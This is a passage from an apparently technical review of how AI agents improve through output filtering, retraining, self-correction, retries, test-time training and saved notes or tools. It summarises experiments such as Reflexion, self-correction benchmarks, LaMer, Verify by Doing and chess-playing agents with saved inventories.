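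They also tried to make the change permanent. They calculated the exact update for each of up to 100 sample queries, then looked for the single fixed update closest to all of them. In a one-layer transformer, this "thought patch" approximated the context's effect on new queries, and the approximation improved with more samples. If a developer stored such a patch in an agent's weights, the agent would keep the effect after the context was gone. However, computing and storing the patch are extra steps that don't happen when a model reads a prompt.

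### Filtering and retraining

The usual way to retain the benefit of selection is to train on the selected answers. Take 1,000 attempts by the agent with *p* = 0.2 and the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones:

1. The agent produces 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones.
2. The judge accepts 180 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the 260 accepted answers are right.
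3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the accepted answers.

If imitation is ideal, the new model's answers to each task have the same distribution as the accepted ones. A fresh instance then succeeds 69% of the time on its first attempt without a judge, because training has moved the benefit of selection from the scaffold's procedure into the weights.

A second round may help as much as the first or not at all. If the judge errs at random on each answer, each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The ratio goes from 1:4 to 9:4 and then to 81:4, which is 95% right. If the judge instead always accepts the same wrong answers and always rejects the same right ones, then after one round the model produces only answers that the judge accepts, so the second filter removes nothing and the success rate stays at 69%. The first round looks the same in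 both cases, so the developer cannot use it to tell them apart.

Mixed difficulty can also make the accuracy of a training set a poor guide to the accuracy of the model trained on it. Suppose half the tasks have *p* = 0.4 and the other half *p* = 0, which again averages 20%. The accepted answers are still 69% correct overall, but most of them come from the easier half. Ideal imitation raises success on that half to 86% and leaves the other half at 0%, so the new model averages 43%.

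*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in general terms for a model that judges its own answers. Its central quantity, the generation–verification gap, is the model's expected score after filtering, task by task, minus its expected score before. In the first example, the gap is 69 − 20 = 49 percentage points. The gain from a round of training is at least the gap minus an imitation error, the difference between the new model's expected score and that of the filtered answers.

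The gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, however accurate the model is. Song and colleagues found a gap close to zero on trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B, the largest model in that test, answered 41% correctly, and filtering by its own judgement changed its accuracy by less than one point. A model that doesn't know a fact has trouble checking it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model was right only 9% of the time, but its gap was 17 points, so filtering nearly tripled its accuracy. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on sudoku, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The gap therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

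In their retraining runs, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and they suspect that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions. The repeated-error case above has the same outcome. Such training can even make later selection less effective. Suppose a model solves a hard task 5% of the time, and its judge always rejects the unusual method that works. Before training, best-of-50 with a perfect judge would have succeeded 92% of the time. Once the model perfectly imitates the accepted answers, it no longer tries that method, so best-of-50 never succeeds.

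### What "sharpening" can and cannot add

A model that trains on answers it generated and judged itself receives no information from outside. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how such a model could improve. They propose that it already contains good answers that take a lot of computation to find, and they use the term "sharpening" for training that lets the model find them with little computation.

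A model that chooses the most likely word at each step can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model begins its answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A" there are ten equally likely endings, so each complete answer that begins with "A" has a probability of 6%. After "B" there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most likely first word leads to "A" and rules out the 40% answer. Sampling several answers and comparing their total probabilities would usually find it.

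Huang and colleagues analyse this case mathematically, using the model's own probability for the complete answer as the judge's score. The developer samples N answers to each of many prompts, keeps the most likely answer to each and fine-tunes the model on those. The model is sharpened when it gives the most likely answer nearly every time on nearly all prompts. Once one complete answer has a probability above one half, choosing the most likely word at each step is certain to find it, so the agent can stop sampling.

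Their guarantee for this method has two main conditions. The first, coverage, is that the original model already gives the best answer reasonably often. The number of samples required grows with the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of that answer; 1/*p* is 5 when *p* is 0.2 and a million when *p* is one in a million. They show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes do better. The second condition, realizability, is that the network can represent the distribution of best-of-N answers. They note that this may fail, and cite work showing that training cannot generally replace long step-by-step reasoning with an immediate answer.

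The guarantee also concerns the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, perfect sharpening reduces its accuracy on that question to zero. The approach depends on the model's confident answers tending to be correct, which has to be tested by experiment. The same caution applies to *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), which models how such training proceeds over time. It represents the solver's ability by the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and the verifier's ability by its uncertainty about its best-of-N answers, so a model could score well on both measures while being confidently wrong.

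### When training pays for itself

If sharpening mostly makes existing answers easier to reach, much of its value is in saved computation, because one large training run replaces the extra computation that selection needs on every task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* likewise describes weight updates as a slower form of consolidation whose gains spread over many tasks.

Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *j* the cost of one judgement and *T* the total one-off cost of training, including the attempts that produced the data. Over *M* tasks, best-of-N costs *M*N(*c* + *j*), while the trained model, which makes one attempt per task, costs *T* + *Mc*. The two are equal when

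*M* = *T* / [N(*c* + *j*) − *c*]

For example, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and judging it costs 2 cents. Best-of-8 then costs 96 cents per task, and a single attempt by the trained model saves 86 cents. Preparing the data takes eight judged attempts at each of 5,000 tasks, which costs $4,800. If fine-tuning costs another $3,800, *T* is $8,600 and training pays for itself after 10,000 tasks.

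The comparison is fair only if the two options succeed about equally often. With the 90/10 judge they roughly do, since best-of-8 succeeds 63% of the time and the ideally trained model 69%. With a perfect judge at run time, best-of-8 would succeed 83% of the time. A buyer who needs that success rate would have to compare best-of-8 with something better than a single attempt by this trained model.

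A scaffold also doesn't need to run all eight attempts on every task. If it stops at the first answer the judge accepts, it averages 3.5 attempts per task with the same 63% success rate. Selection then costs 42 cents per task, the saving from training shrinks to 32 cents, and the break-even point rises to about 26,900 tasks. An agent that handles 100 tasks a day would need almost nine months to break even, and the developer may well have replaced the underlying model by then.

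Unlike training, saving a note takes almost no compute at the start, but each reading of the note adds a little. For an agent with few tasks left, a note may be the better choice even if training would produce the larger gain.

### Choosing among changes that do nothing

A developer can select among changes to the agent as well as among answers, for instance by testing many edited prompts and keeping the highest-scoring one. The winner's score tends to overstate its quality, because scores depend partly on luck. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how large this overstatement is when there is no improvement.

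They imagine a null loop. It scores the initial agent and N proposed changes on a fixed set of development tasks, and it adopts a proposal whenever its score beats that of the current agent. Every proposal is exactly as good as the original. If the errors in the scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the agent at the end is simply the one with the luckiest score out of N + 1. The expected apparent gain is

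σ × *m*ₙ, with *n* = N + 1

where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose every agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. A score then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 99 useless proposals, *n* is 100 and *m*ₙ is 2.51, so the expected apparent gain is about 12.5 points, from about 50% to about 62.5%. The loop would also accept an average of 4.2 "improvements" along the way, which would look like a history of progress. This is because the *i*th agent tested has a 1/*i* chance of having the highest score so far, and these chances add up to 4.2 from *i* = 2 to 100. On fresh tasks with an unbiased grader, the expected gain is zero.

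Even trying only five useless wordings of a note on those 100 tasks gives an expected apparent gain of 6.3 points. Using 400 tasks instead of 100 halves the standard deviation, and with it the false gain. The false gain also depends on how many candidates the loop has scored, regardless of how many rounds that took.

The independence assumption matters because the candidates all face the same tasks. If half the tasks are so easy that every agent solves them and half are so hard that none does, all the scores are equal and the loop accepts nothing. In a less extreme case, each agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, with independent outcomes on each attempt. The average is still 50%, but σ is 3 points and the expected false gain from 99 proposals is about 7.5 points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore present their result as a reference point, not as a bound on real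 loops, where new proposals also depend on earlier results.

A developer can directly measure the false gain from choosing lucky scores by running a control loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that cannot help. The developer can also require a proposal to win by more than chance would explain, or test the final agent on held-out tasks. These methods remove the bias from choosing a lucky score, but not any errors that the grader shares with the development judge.

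Held-out tasks don't remove the noise either. If the old and new agents each attempt 100 fresh tasks at around 50% accuracy, with independent results, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A real improvement of 5 points could easily fail to show up, and a useless change could appear to add 5 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 1,250 tasks for each agent.

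## Experiments within a single task: reflection, resampling and temporary learning

The success rates in the last section were based on assumed values of *p* and of the judge's errors. Experiments replace these assumptions with measurements. They also include agents that can read their earlier attempts when they retry a task, which the formulas leave out. How much a retry helps depends mostly on how the agent learns that it failed, and the gain can disappear when methods are compared at equal budgets.

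### Lessons for another try at the same task

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a collection of simulated rooms described in text. In one task the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first try it picks up the mug, looks for the lamp on the wrong desk and fails. It then writes a lesson saying that the lamp is on desk 1. The scaffold resets the room, and the agent reads the lesson, goes to desk 1 and succeeds. The lesson works because the second try takes place in the same room. It would lead the agent to the wrong place in a room where the lamp stands on a shelf.

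Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. A comparison agent with the same resets but no lessons stopped improving between its sixth and seventh tries and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Lessons made no clear difference on WebShop, a simulated online store, and Shinn and colleagues ended that test after four tries. They concluded that the method struggles with tasks that require very varied exploration.

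In programming tasks, the agent wrote its own unit tests and submitted its program once it passed them. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. Much of the difference arose because the agent's tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

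Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With tests but no written criticism, the agent still solved 60%. With criticism but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not recognise a correct program and kept editing it. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the order of the results is more informative than the size of the differences.

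### Self-correction without an answer key

In Reflexion's question-answering tests, the scaffold compared each answer with an answer key and allowed retries only on the wrong ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain came from the key. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the scaffold stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. In the other, the model had to decide without the key whether to change its answer.

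| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds with the key | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Because the answer key prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, accuracy cannot fall. On multiple-choice questions, the key also makes guessing effective. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so after a wrong first answer, random guessing among the other four finds the right one within two tries half the time. Guessing would therefore have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached through reflection. It would have given GPT-4 91%, above its actual 85.5%.

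Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics questions. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. GPT-4 was tested on samples of 200 questions, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 correct answers.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem with one of Self-Refine's results. On a task that involved writing a text that includes a given set of concepts, Self-Refine reported a rise from 44% to 67% after seven calls to the model. However, its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its prompt for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and refining that draft reduced the score to 75.1%. Much of the apparent benefit of reflection on this task therefore came from clearer instructions.

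These models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning, including checks on it, before they answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in that reasoning with the ones that followed. Most later reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Because the comparison starts at the first candidate answer, it doesn't measure how useful the reasoning before that answer is.

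Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct mistakes because they don't know better. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In his simplest example the question is 1 + 1. A model whose reply already contains "The answer is 3" stops there, but it corrects the same sentence when it comes from the user. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

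1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For example, a model with this blind spot that recovers from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only 28.4% of its own.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if a user had written them. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A blind spot explains why the models had missed those errors in their own output, but they may have missed the rest because they lacked knowledge that rereading can't supply.

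Tsui reduced the blind spot by 89.3% by adding the word "Wait" after the error, and by 76.0% by fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors. A new instance keeps the fine-tuned weights, but it benefits from "Wait" only if the scaffold adds the word every time.

Longer corrections are not reliably better. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models the correct answer and asked them to find the flaws in their earlier reasoning. Accuracy still fell as the corrections grew beyond a certain length, in both reasoning and ordinary models. Harder problems may lead to longer corrections, so the correlation does not show that length causes the errors.

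### Repairing an answer or starting again

Each round of correction in Huang and colleagues' experiments takes two extra calls to the model, one for the review and one for the new answer. A scaffold could instead use those two calls to generate two new answers and select the better one (best-of-2). Correction is the better use of the calls only if it succeeds more often than best-of-2.

With a perfect judge and a single-attempt success rate of *p* = 0.2, repair has to work more than 36% of the time. After a failure, however, the task is more likely to be a hard one, and on a task with *p* = 0.05 repair needs to work only about 10% of the time. The calculation assumes that every call uses the same amount of compute, which slightly favours repair because a review also includes the earlier attempt in its input.

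Huang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise one another's answers to mathematics questions. They compared it with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among independent answers. With six responses each, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. Debate did beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, so without the voting comparison researchers could easily have credited that gain to the criticism.

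More recently, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) compared Reflexion with plain retries on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with long reasoning turned off. With three attempts at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Reflexion solved 12.1% of tasks and plain retries solved 12.9%. Reflexion was about one percentage point ahead on both Minesweeper and WebShop. For a model this weak, writing lessons between attempts added almost nothing beyond the benefit of retrying.

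### Learning from scores in the context

Criticism in words is not the only feedback an agent can put in its context. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, used numbers instead, in a method they call in-context reinforcement learning prompting. (Another Song led the work on the generation–verification gap.) The procedure keeps the weights fixed:

1. The model attempts the task.
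2. A judge, which can be the same model under a different prompt, scores the attempt.
3. The scaffold stores the attempt and its scores, and puts everything stored so far into the next prompt.
4. An instruction asks the model either to try something different from all its earlier attempts or to build on the ones that scored best. In the version that did best, the two instructions alternate.

One test was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined as (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 attempted 100 problems up to 50 times each and scored its own steps. The method solved 90% of them, compared with 49% for best-of-N, 47% for Self-Refine and 44% for Reflexion.

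A single attempt solved 6% of the problems, and best-of-N selection with fifty attempts solved 49%, with an exact checker picking out any correct answer. If every attempt at every problem had the same probability of success, *p* = 0.06, fifty independent attempts would have solved 95% of the problems. If instead half the problems had *p* = 0.12 and the other half *p* = 0, one attempt would solve 6% and fifty would solve 50%, very close to the actual results. The real problems probably don't divide so neatly, but many of them were too hard for plain resampling at this budget.

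The method with scores therefore solved many problems that fifty independent attempts did not. Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set every score to zero or kept only the three most recent attempts. Asking the model for something different each time, without scores, did much worse than the full method, so the gain is unlikely to have come just from trying more varied answers.

The 90% is the share of problems for which at least one of the 50 attempts was right, so a user would still need a way to recognise the right one. That is easy in the Game of 24 and hard in much other work. Song and colleagues' method also takes more computation than best-of-50 for the same number of attempts, because the model rereads its earlier attempts. If all attempts have the same length, it reads the equivalent of 0 + 1 + … + 49 = 1,225 earlier attempts over the run. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated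 science experiments, Song and colleagues also compared the methods by their cost in dollars, and theirs still performed better.

The stored attempts cover one problem at a time. When GPT-4.1 gets a new set of four numbers, it starts again with the same weights and no scores to read.

### Training a model to use its retries

Developers can train a model to make better use of its retries. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduces LaMer, a method that does this with reinforcement learning over groups of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection, which stays in its context for the next attempt.

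Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt only for its own result, so it doesn't favour one failure over another. LaMer also gives an attempt credit for the rewards of later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further on. If the reward for success is 1, a failed first attempt earns about 0.6 when the second succeeds, and about 0.36 when only the third does. This favours failures that reveal something useful for later attempts, such as where the mines are on a Minesweeper board.

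The table shows the share of tasks Qwen3-4B solved within one, two and three attempts. GiGPO was the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the comparison.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None | 6.8% | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | None | 4.5% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
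| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | None | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On a second attempt, the GiGPO model solved only 6% of the Minesweeper boards it had failed at first, while the LaMer model solved 40% of those it had failed. Measurements of the attempts suggest that the gap arose partly because ordinary training had made them much more alike, so a retry tended to repeat the failure.

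LaMer trains a model to explore and to use what earlier attempts revealed, and the weights retain this tendency after a task ends. The model's findings about a particular board are lost because they are held only in the context. On a new board, a fresh instance has a 44.1% chance of succeeding at its first attempt, regardless of what an earlier instance learned on the previous board. For a user who allows only one attempt, the GiGPO model is the better choice on two of the three tasks.

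The training is also one of the few changes in these experiments that were tested on new kinds of task. The researchers trained the model on four types of household task in ALFWorld and tested it on two others. On tasks that involve cooling an object, the LaMer model succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 42.8% with prompting alone. On tasks that involve moving two objects, the rates were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. Both training methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took two to three times as long because its attempts must run one after another.

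### A scaffold rewritten for one task

An agent can change its scaffold during a task without keeping the changes afterwards. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with an Actor, which does the work, and an Evaluator, which uses tools to inspect the result. Each has its own editable instructions and procedures, and after each round an Editor proposes changes to either one. The weights stay fixed, and the agent receives no benchmark scores or reference answers while it works.

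Suppose the task is to prepare a budget in a spreadsheet. The first Evaluator checks that the expected headings are present, but a wrong budget can easily pass that check. A revised Evaluator reads the expense and revenue cells so that it can check the totals. Before the scaffold adopts a revised Evaluator, a reviewer compares its findings with the old Evaluator's on the same outputs. A revised Actor has to produce a new output that is judged better than the old Actor's.

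The method makes six attempts at each task over three rounds. Lin and colleagues compared it with a single attempt, with the best of six attempts as chosen by the original Evaluator, and with a search over versions of the agent that had access to the benchmark's scores. The last row of the table gives average quality scores, and the other rows give pass rates.

| Tasks | One attempt | Best of six | Verify by Doing | Search with benchmark scores |
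|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 office workflows (AutomationBench) | 22.3% | 31.2% | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| 97 banking conversations (τ³ Banking) | 35.1% | 40.5% | 49.5% | 56.4% |
| 133 professional documents (from GDPval) | 70.8% | 76.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |

Better judging may account for most of the gain over best-of-six. When Lin and colleagues used the revised Evaluators to choose among the original six attempts at each office workflow, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points without any new work from the Actor. The full method beat best-of-six by 5.8 points. Because the revised Evaluators had developed during full runs on the same tasks, these figures don't show exactly how much of the gain came from judging and how much from the Actor's work. Both methods made six attempts per task, but the full method used extra computation for inspections, edits and reviews.

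Some of the changes look useful beyond the task that produced them. In a marketing task, the Actor failed to find a contact sheet, and the Evaluator retrieved it using an operation the Actor had missed. The Editor turned this into an instruction for the Actor and a check on future claims that a file is unavailable. The software discards both changes before the next task, when it restores the original instructions and clears the history.

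In Ren and colleagues' notation, the agent changed its scaffold, Σ, during the task and then changed it back. A researcher who inspected the files halfway through would find a modified agent, but the next task starts with the original one. Researchers who compare an agent's files before and after an episode therefore have to collect the second set after the reset.

### Weights trained for one task and then discarded

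Test-time training also adapts the model to the task at hand, but does so by updating its weights. Niu and colleagues describe methods that update anything from a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to the whole model. Because the task comes without an answer key, the system may, for example, train the model to be more confident in its prediction, or to give the same answer to different versions of the same input.

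In the linear model from the last section, one training step moved the weight *W* from 0 to 2. If a system takes that step, returns its answer and then resets *W* to 0, the next task starts as if the training had never happened.

A system for unrelated tasks often has good reason to restore the weights after each task, because an update that fits one task very well may make the model worse at the next. Suppose the next task's rule is that the answer is minus the input, so the right answer for the input 3 is −3. A model that kept *W* = 2 would start by predicting 6, while one restored to *W* = 0 would predict 0, which is closer.

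Niu and colleagues define learning at test time by changes in the model's state that are "persistent or semi-persistent", in contrast to extra computation, which usually doesn't change that state. The same training step can produce either kind of change, depending on whether the software keeps the result. The gain from training an adapter ends with the task if the software then deletes the adapter. If the adapter is kept, later tasks start from a changed agent, which researchers can test to see whether it is better.

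### What a reset throws away

Fifty scored attempts at a Game of 24 problem, or the Evaluator's checks in *Verify by Doing*, are useful records if somebody saves them before the reset. But even a high score on the original task is weak evidence of how much a fresh instance would gain from those records. For example, the Reflexion agent's note about desk 1 and the instruction for finding a contact sheet each helped with one task, but only the instruction has an obvious use on other tasks.

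Lin and colleagues say they have not tested transfer across tasks. A modest extension of their experiment could test it by saving the scaffold from one office workflow and comparing it with the original scaffold on held-out workflows.

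## Experiments on saved notes, skills and tools

To test whether saved files help on later tasks, some researchers have cleared the context after each task and kept the files. The weights stay fixed, and each new instance receives only the text and code that earlier instances saved. If it does better on new tasks by more than chance would explain, the saved files caused the improvement.

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) followed eight models through 20 rounds of this in chess, and smaller sets of models through three other games.

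### Twenty rounds of chess

The agent plays each game in a new context. It can inspect the position, try out variations on a separate board and run Python code. It also has an inventory of tools, written strategies and notes from earlier rounds. After a batch of training games, the same model reads the records of those games and proposes a revised inventory. Singh and colleagues write the update as

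*I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*ₘ(*I*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

where *I*ₜ is the inventory after *t* rounds, *E*ₜ is the evidence from the latest training games, and *U*ₘ is the revision that the model *M* carries out. The inventory belongs to the scaffold, Σ in the earlier notation.

Ordinary software then checks that the new files have the right form and run without errors. It does not check that they improve the agent's play, so a harmful revision can pass. But no revision is kept because of a lucky score, the cause of the false gains in the null loop that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe.

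In the main test, called Hard chess, the opponent is Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The researchers weakened it by limiting its search and lowering its skill setting, which runs from 0 to 20. At each checkpoint, meaning the start of the run and the end of every round, the current inventory plays three sets of games:

- **Training:** 16 games against skill levels 1 to 8. The model reviews these, along with a rating of each of its moves by Stockfish at full skill.
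- **Held-out:** 12 games against levels 3 to 8. The model never sees the games or their results when it revises the inventory.
- **Held-out, stronger opponent:** 12 games against level 12, which is above anything in training.

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the score is the percentage of available points.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% on the ordinary held-out games before any learning, and averaged 73.3% over the last five checkpoints. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 66.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near 0% to 36.9%, gaining about as much as Fable. Claude Opus 4.8 improved modestly, mainly in a version with easier opponents. Several other models stayed close to their starting scores and a few got worse, although all of them had the same number of chances to revise their files. Gains against level 12 were generally smaller or less consistent.

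Each starting score is based on only 12 games, so Fable's starting score has a standard error of up to 14 points. Fable's 36-point rise is still more than twice the standard error of the difference, but a 10-point change between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

The most successful agents saved working software. GPT-5.6 Sol at first chose its moves itself and lost pieces. After one round, it had written a chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves. In a held-out game at checkpoint 18, the engine chose every move and won. Fable also wrote an engine and fixed it after specific failures. For example, when one game reached the limit of 300 moves (counting both sides) and scored zero, Fable changed the engine to value a draw more highly as the limit approached.

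The held-out games are new, but they have the same starting position and range of opponents as the training games. After losing a training game, Sol added a bad queen move to a list of moves to avoid in specific positions. The same position later came up in a held-out game, and the engine played a knight move instead. When Singh and colleagues deleted the entry, later versions of the engine chose the queen move again. This is a clean removal test, but the fix is much like the answer cache discussed earlier, because it helps only when the exact position recurs.

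The agents learned similarly in Go on a 5 × 5 board and in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. Fable's held-out score in Go rose from 20% to 80%, and from 0% to 50% against a stronger opponent. In Hex, Sol's rose from 40% to 77.5%, and from 28.1% to 78.1% against a stronger opponent. Opus 5 improved substantially in Go, but its score dropped sharply at the last checkpoint because of a mistake in a tool it had written.

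The ranking changed again in NetHack, a long dungeon game in which the player sees only part of the map. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, while Sol's fell from about 570 to 420. How well a model learns from saved files in one game therefore does not reliably predict how well it will do in another.

### What a gain costs

All the agents had the same number of rounds, but some spent far more on each round. Singh and colleagues calculate the learning cost by adding up the price of the model calls for training games and revisions, including revisions the software rejected. They leave out the held-out games, which only measure the result. They define plasticity as the gain in held-out score divided by the learning cost, and report it in points per $1,000.

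The plain ratio falls if an agent keeps spending after it has stopped improving. If an agent gains 30 points for its first $100 and then spends another $200 without improving, its plasticity drops from 300 to 100 points per $1,000, although it learned just as quickly. To avoid this, Singh and colleagues fit a smooth rising curve to the scores and calculate the ratio at the checkpoint where the curve has completed 90% of its rise. In NetHack, Opus 5.5 reached that checkpoint after spending $1,073, with a fitted gain of 66.25 points on a rescaled score, which gives 61.75 points per $1,000.

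Across chess, Go and Hex combined, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Opus 5 gained 233, Fable 57 and Opus 4.8 only 14. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, showed no reliable gain and was scored as zero. Fable reached the highest score, but Sol gained about five times as many points per dollar in reaching its lower score. Fable would therefore suit someone with a large budget who needs strong play, while Sol would suit someone who needs a modest gain cheaply.

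These figures depend on what the companies charge, so a price cut would raise a model's plasticity without any change in how it learns. They also exclude the cost of using the inventory afterwards, such as the added cost of running a slow saved tool in every later game.

### Saved tools that agents ignore

A saved tool helps only if the next instance uses it. Singh and colleagues counted "relevant decisions", meaning moves that at least one saved item could have helped the agent choose or play. After the first round, about 98% of chess moves qualified. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models under test, labelled the decisions, and an item counted as used only if the logs showed the agent reading or running the file.

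Luna made about 98% of its relevant chess decisions without using anything it had saved. That share was about 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for GPT-5.5, but only 2% to 6% for Fable, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol. Across 19 combinations of model and game, agents that used their saved files more tended to gain more.

An agent can get better at using its saved files and still perform worse. In Go, Opus 4.8 went from using a saved item without an identified error in around 60% of relevant decisions to doing so in 93%, but its held-out score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25% over the same run. A developer who watched only the logs would have missed the decline.

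Two other cases help explain how this can happen. By checkpoint 20, GPT-5.5 had notes and code ruling out a certain early knight capture, but it took its move from a stored list of opening moves before those checks ran, so it made the capture and lost. Luna had been running out of its 64 model calls per game, so its notes eventually included an instruction to copy the first move in the list of legal moves. At the last checkpoint, 65% of its held-out moves were the first on the list, including one that allowed checkmate on the next turn.

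Singh and colleagues warn that their reuse figures are observational. An agent may play badly because its tool is poor, because it applies a good tool badly, or because the tool helps only with moves that don't decide the game. Forcing Luna to run its saved tools, or giving them to Sol, would help separate these explanations.

### The missing comparison

The experiment shows that the agents' files can transfer a gain to fresh instances, but not how much of that gain came from playing. Between games, the model also gets extra computation to write and test software, which might help even if it had never seen a game. Singh and colleagues suggest one control that could separate the two effects, which is to give the same model the same budget for revising its inventory but no feedback from games. They did not run it.

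The gap matters because Sol wrote its engine after a single round. A model that has read about chess programming in training might write much the same engine if simply asked to prepare for a chess match. Fable's fix for the 300-move limit and Sol's list of bad moves look more like things the models learned by playing. But no figure shows how much of the 36 points came from each kind of change.

The chess agents also had feedback from a far stronger player, because Stockfish at full skill rated every move during training. Feedback in Go and Hex came from simpler rules, such as whether the agent had missed an immediate win, and in NetHack nobody told the agents what the best action would have been. The gains in Go and Hex are therefore better evidence that agents can learn without expert feedback.

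### Playbooks and their limits

Success in games depends on writing a good program, but office work may depend more on remembering facts about a particular system. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) saves this kind of knowledge in a "playbook", a list of short entries that the model reads with each task. An entry might be a strategy, a piece of code or a warning about a common mistake.

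The method uses the same model in three roles. A Generator attempts a task and notes which entries were helpful or misleading. A Reflector draws lessons from the attempt. A Curator turns the lessons into new or changed entries, which ordinary code merges into the list. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it was helpful or harmful, so the system can edit one entry without changing the others.

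Zhang and colleagues chose small edits because complete rewrites can destroy what the agent has learned. They ran an earlier method in which the model rewrites its whole memory at every step. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

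The main test, AppWorld, is a simulated set of everyday applications, such as email and file storage, which agents control by writing code. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% across four completion rates without a playbook. After building one on separate training tasks, it averaged 59.4% on the test tasks. It averaged only 46.0% when its context was filled with solved training tasks instead, so the gain came from more than seeing examples. The agent still averaged 57.2% when it built the playbook without the correct answers to the training tasks, because it could learn from whether its code ran or failed.

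In a second arrangement, the agent went through the test tasks in order and updated its playbook after each one. Every task was new when the agent attempted it. The agent averaged 56.1% when it started with an empty playbook and 59.5% when it had first built one on the training tasks.

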